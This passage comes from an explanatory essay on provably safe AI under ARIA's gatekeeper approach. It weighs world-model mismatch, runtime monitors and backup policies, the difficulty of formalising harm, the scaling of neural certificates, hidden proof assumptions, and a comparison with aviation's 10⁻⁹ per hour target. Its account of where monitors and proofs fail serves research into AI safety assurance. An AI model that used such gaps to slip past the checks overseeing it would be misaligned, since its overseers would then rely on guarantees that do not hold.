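A proof covers only the world model, and the real world may differ from it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include every effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where feasible. It can also contain a set of possible worlds instead of one. Dalrymple adds a monitor that checks incoming data against the model, and a backup policy whose guarantees hold in a wider range of situations.

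These answers are reasonable, but they have drawbacks. In the corridor, allowing for a slippery floor raised the certified bound from 1.23% to 6.25%, and the agent typically failed about three times before the betting monitor raised an alarm. A warehouse might accept that, but such an alarm would come too late for a harm that must not happen even once, which is the kind that most worries the people who proposed the gatekeeper.

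Caution also helps only with changes that someone thought to include. For example, widening the range of u does not account for a fault that moves the agent directly into cell 6.

### Defining harm

Dalrymple expected critics to object that no formal definition can capture real-world safety. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest writing definitions for particular settings, or using several specifications at once so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

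Whether a run counts as harmful under the example specification depends on the details. If a grid controller prevents a blackout at a hospital but cuts the power to one patient at home who would otherwise have been fine, the run counts as harmful, however many people the controller saved. If the same patient would have lost power anyway, the run doesn't count as harmful, even if the controller made the outage longer. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a vehicle that is already moving, since it could mean braking, coasting or never having set off.

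Safety specifications are easier to write for narrow tasks. Engineers can agree on the permitted voltage range of a grid, and a proof that the voltage stays within that range is useful even if it doesn't cover every way the grid could hurt someone. No comparable set of agreed limits exists for a general-purpose assistant. Using several specifications doesn't solve this if they all omit the same harm. Ammann treats part of the problem as political, because a specification sets an acceptable level of risk for people who may disagree about it. The programme funds research on how to settle such disagreements.

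### Reaching systems of frontier size

Fully verified neural certificates cover systems with at most about five state variables, and policies far smaller than a frontier model. But the gatekeeper doesn't require a proof about the whole frontier model, because its training loop may prune or distil the model into a smaller network for one task. Dalrymple also allows a verifier that checks the agent's decisions while it runs, which can avoid an exponentially large calculation in advance. A shield for tool-using agents bounds the harm without examining the language model, but only where a few facts describe everything relevant.

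Better AI could also do more of the proving. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Until recently, such work took experts years. The result is strong evidence that finding proofs is getting easier. It is weaker evidence about learned agents in the physical world, because no one has specified how pedestrians behave in the way that processor instructions are specified.

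Ammann argues that neural certificates suit this division of labour because AI can do the hard search and a small trusted program can check the result with far less computation. The earlier experiments only partly support this. In the VeRecycle tests, checking a certificate took about a tenth as long as producing one, but a better search doesn't reduce the number of grid cells to check. To make checking easier, a frontier model would have to find certificates with a different structure, for example by splitting a large system into parts that a verifier can check separately.

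### A low number with unread assumptions

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post, describes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It claims that if all cars obey the rules, they will cause accidents only when their sensors are wrong. A later edit adds exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. The theorem may well be correct and useful, but a buyer who hears only "provably safe" will expect protection from careless pedestrians, which the theorem doesn't offer.

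The usual remedy is to review the assumptions along with the proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) tells reviewers to check how well the verified model matches the implemented system and whether they can trace the assumptions. Ammann expects this review to become the main human task once AI does the proving, and wants tools that expose hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Ammann also points out that a regulator needs a way to confirm that a vendor's proof covers the system being sold.

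This reply is convincing when the list of assumptions is short. It is less convincing for a world model with thousands of AI-written components, where an auditor still has to find the one case that matters. Evaluations also have hidden assumptions, and usually nobody writes them down.

### The distance to aviation's target

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as critical as aircraft should meet standards at least as strict. Under European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309), a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Such a condition usually means the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths.

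The guidance derives this number from the historical accident rate. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together, which the guidance divides among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, leaving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Failure bounds for learned agents are per episode, so a comparison requires knowing how long an episode lasts. The table converts each figure to expected failures per hour. Expected failures can be added across episodes even if the episodes are not independent.

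| Figure | Original unit | Assumed duration | Expected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation target for one failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | None needed | 10⁻⁹ |
| ARIA's example specification | 10⁻⁴ per run | One year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ARIA's example specification | 10⁻⁴ per run | One minute | 0.006 |
| Best logarithmic certificates | 10⁻⁶ per episode | One minute | 0.00006 |
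| Certificate for the XV-15 tilt-rotor | 5% per transition to forward flight | One transition per flight hour | 0.05 |
| 300 trials without a failure | 1% per episode | One minute | 0.6 |

ARIA's 10⁻⁴ could be close to the aviation target or six million times weaker, depending on how long a run lasts, which the example doesn't specify. The best certificates are 60,000 times weaker than the target if their episodes last a minute, and they cover only small simulated tasks. The bound for the tilt-rotor, the most aircraft-like example, is 50 million times weaker.

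Those ratios exaggerate the difference in danger. The tilt-rotor's policy succeeded in every simulation, and breaching the limits set in a proof does not necessarily mean crashing. The aviation figure is also an average over flights, whereas a certificate covers every starting state in its set, so in that respect ARIA is asking for a stronger guarantee than the aviation figure provides.

Testing alone can't practically establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running continuously. A proof could in principle establish it. With one-minute episodes, the proof would have to bound the probability of failure per episode at 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and a logarithmic certificate would have to rise by 24.8, compared with 13.8 for a bound of 10⁻⁶.

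Modeling the disturbances is harder. If an episode has 500 steps and the engineer truncates a normal distribution, the cutoff must be about 7.6 standard deviations out for the omitted disturbances to be rarer than the failures the bound allows. Nobody has enough wind measurements to know whether gusts still follow a normal distribution that far out.

Aviation authorities require software to be developed under a process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse. They don't require a proved failure probability for software, and use such probabilities mainly for physical parts, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Requiring one for a learned controller would therefore impose a requirement that aircraft software has never had to meet.
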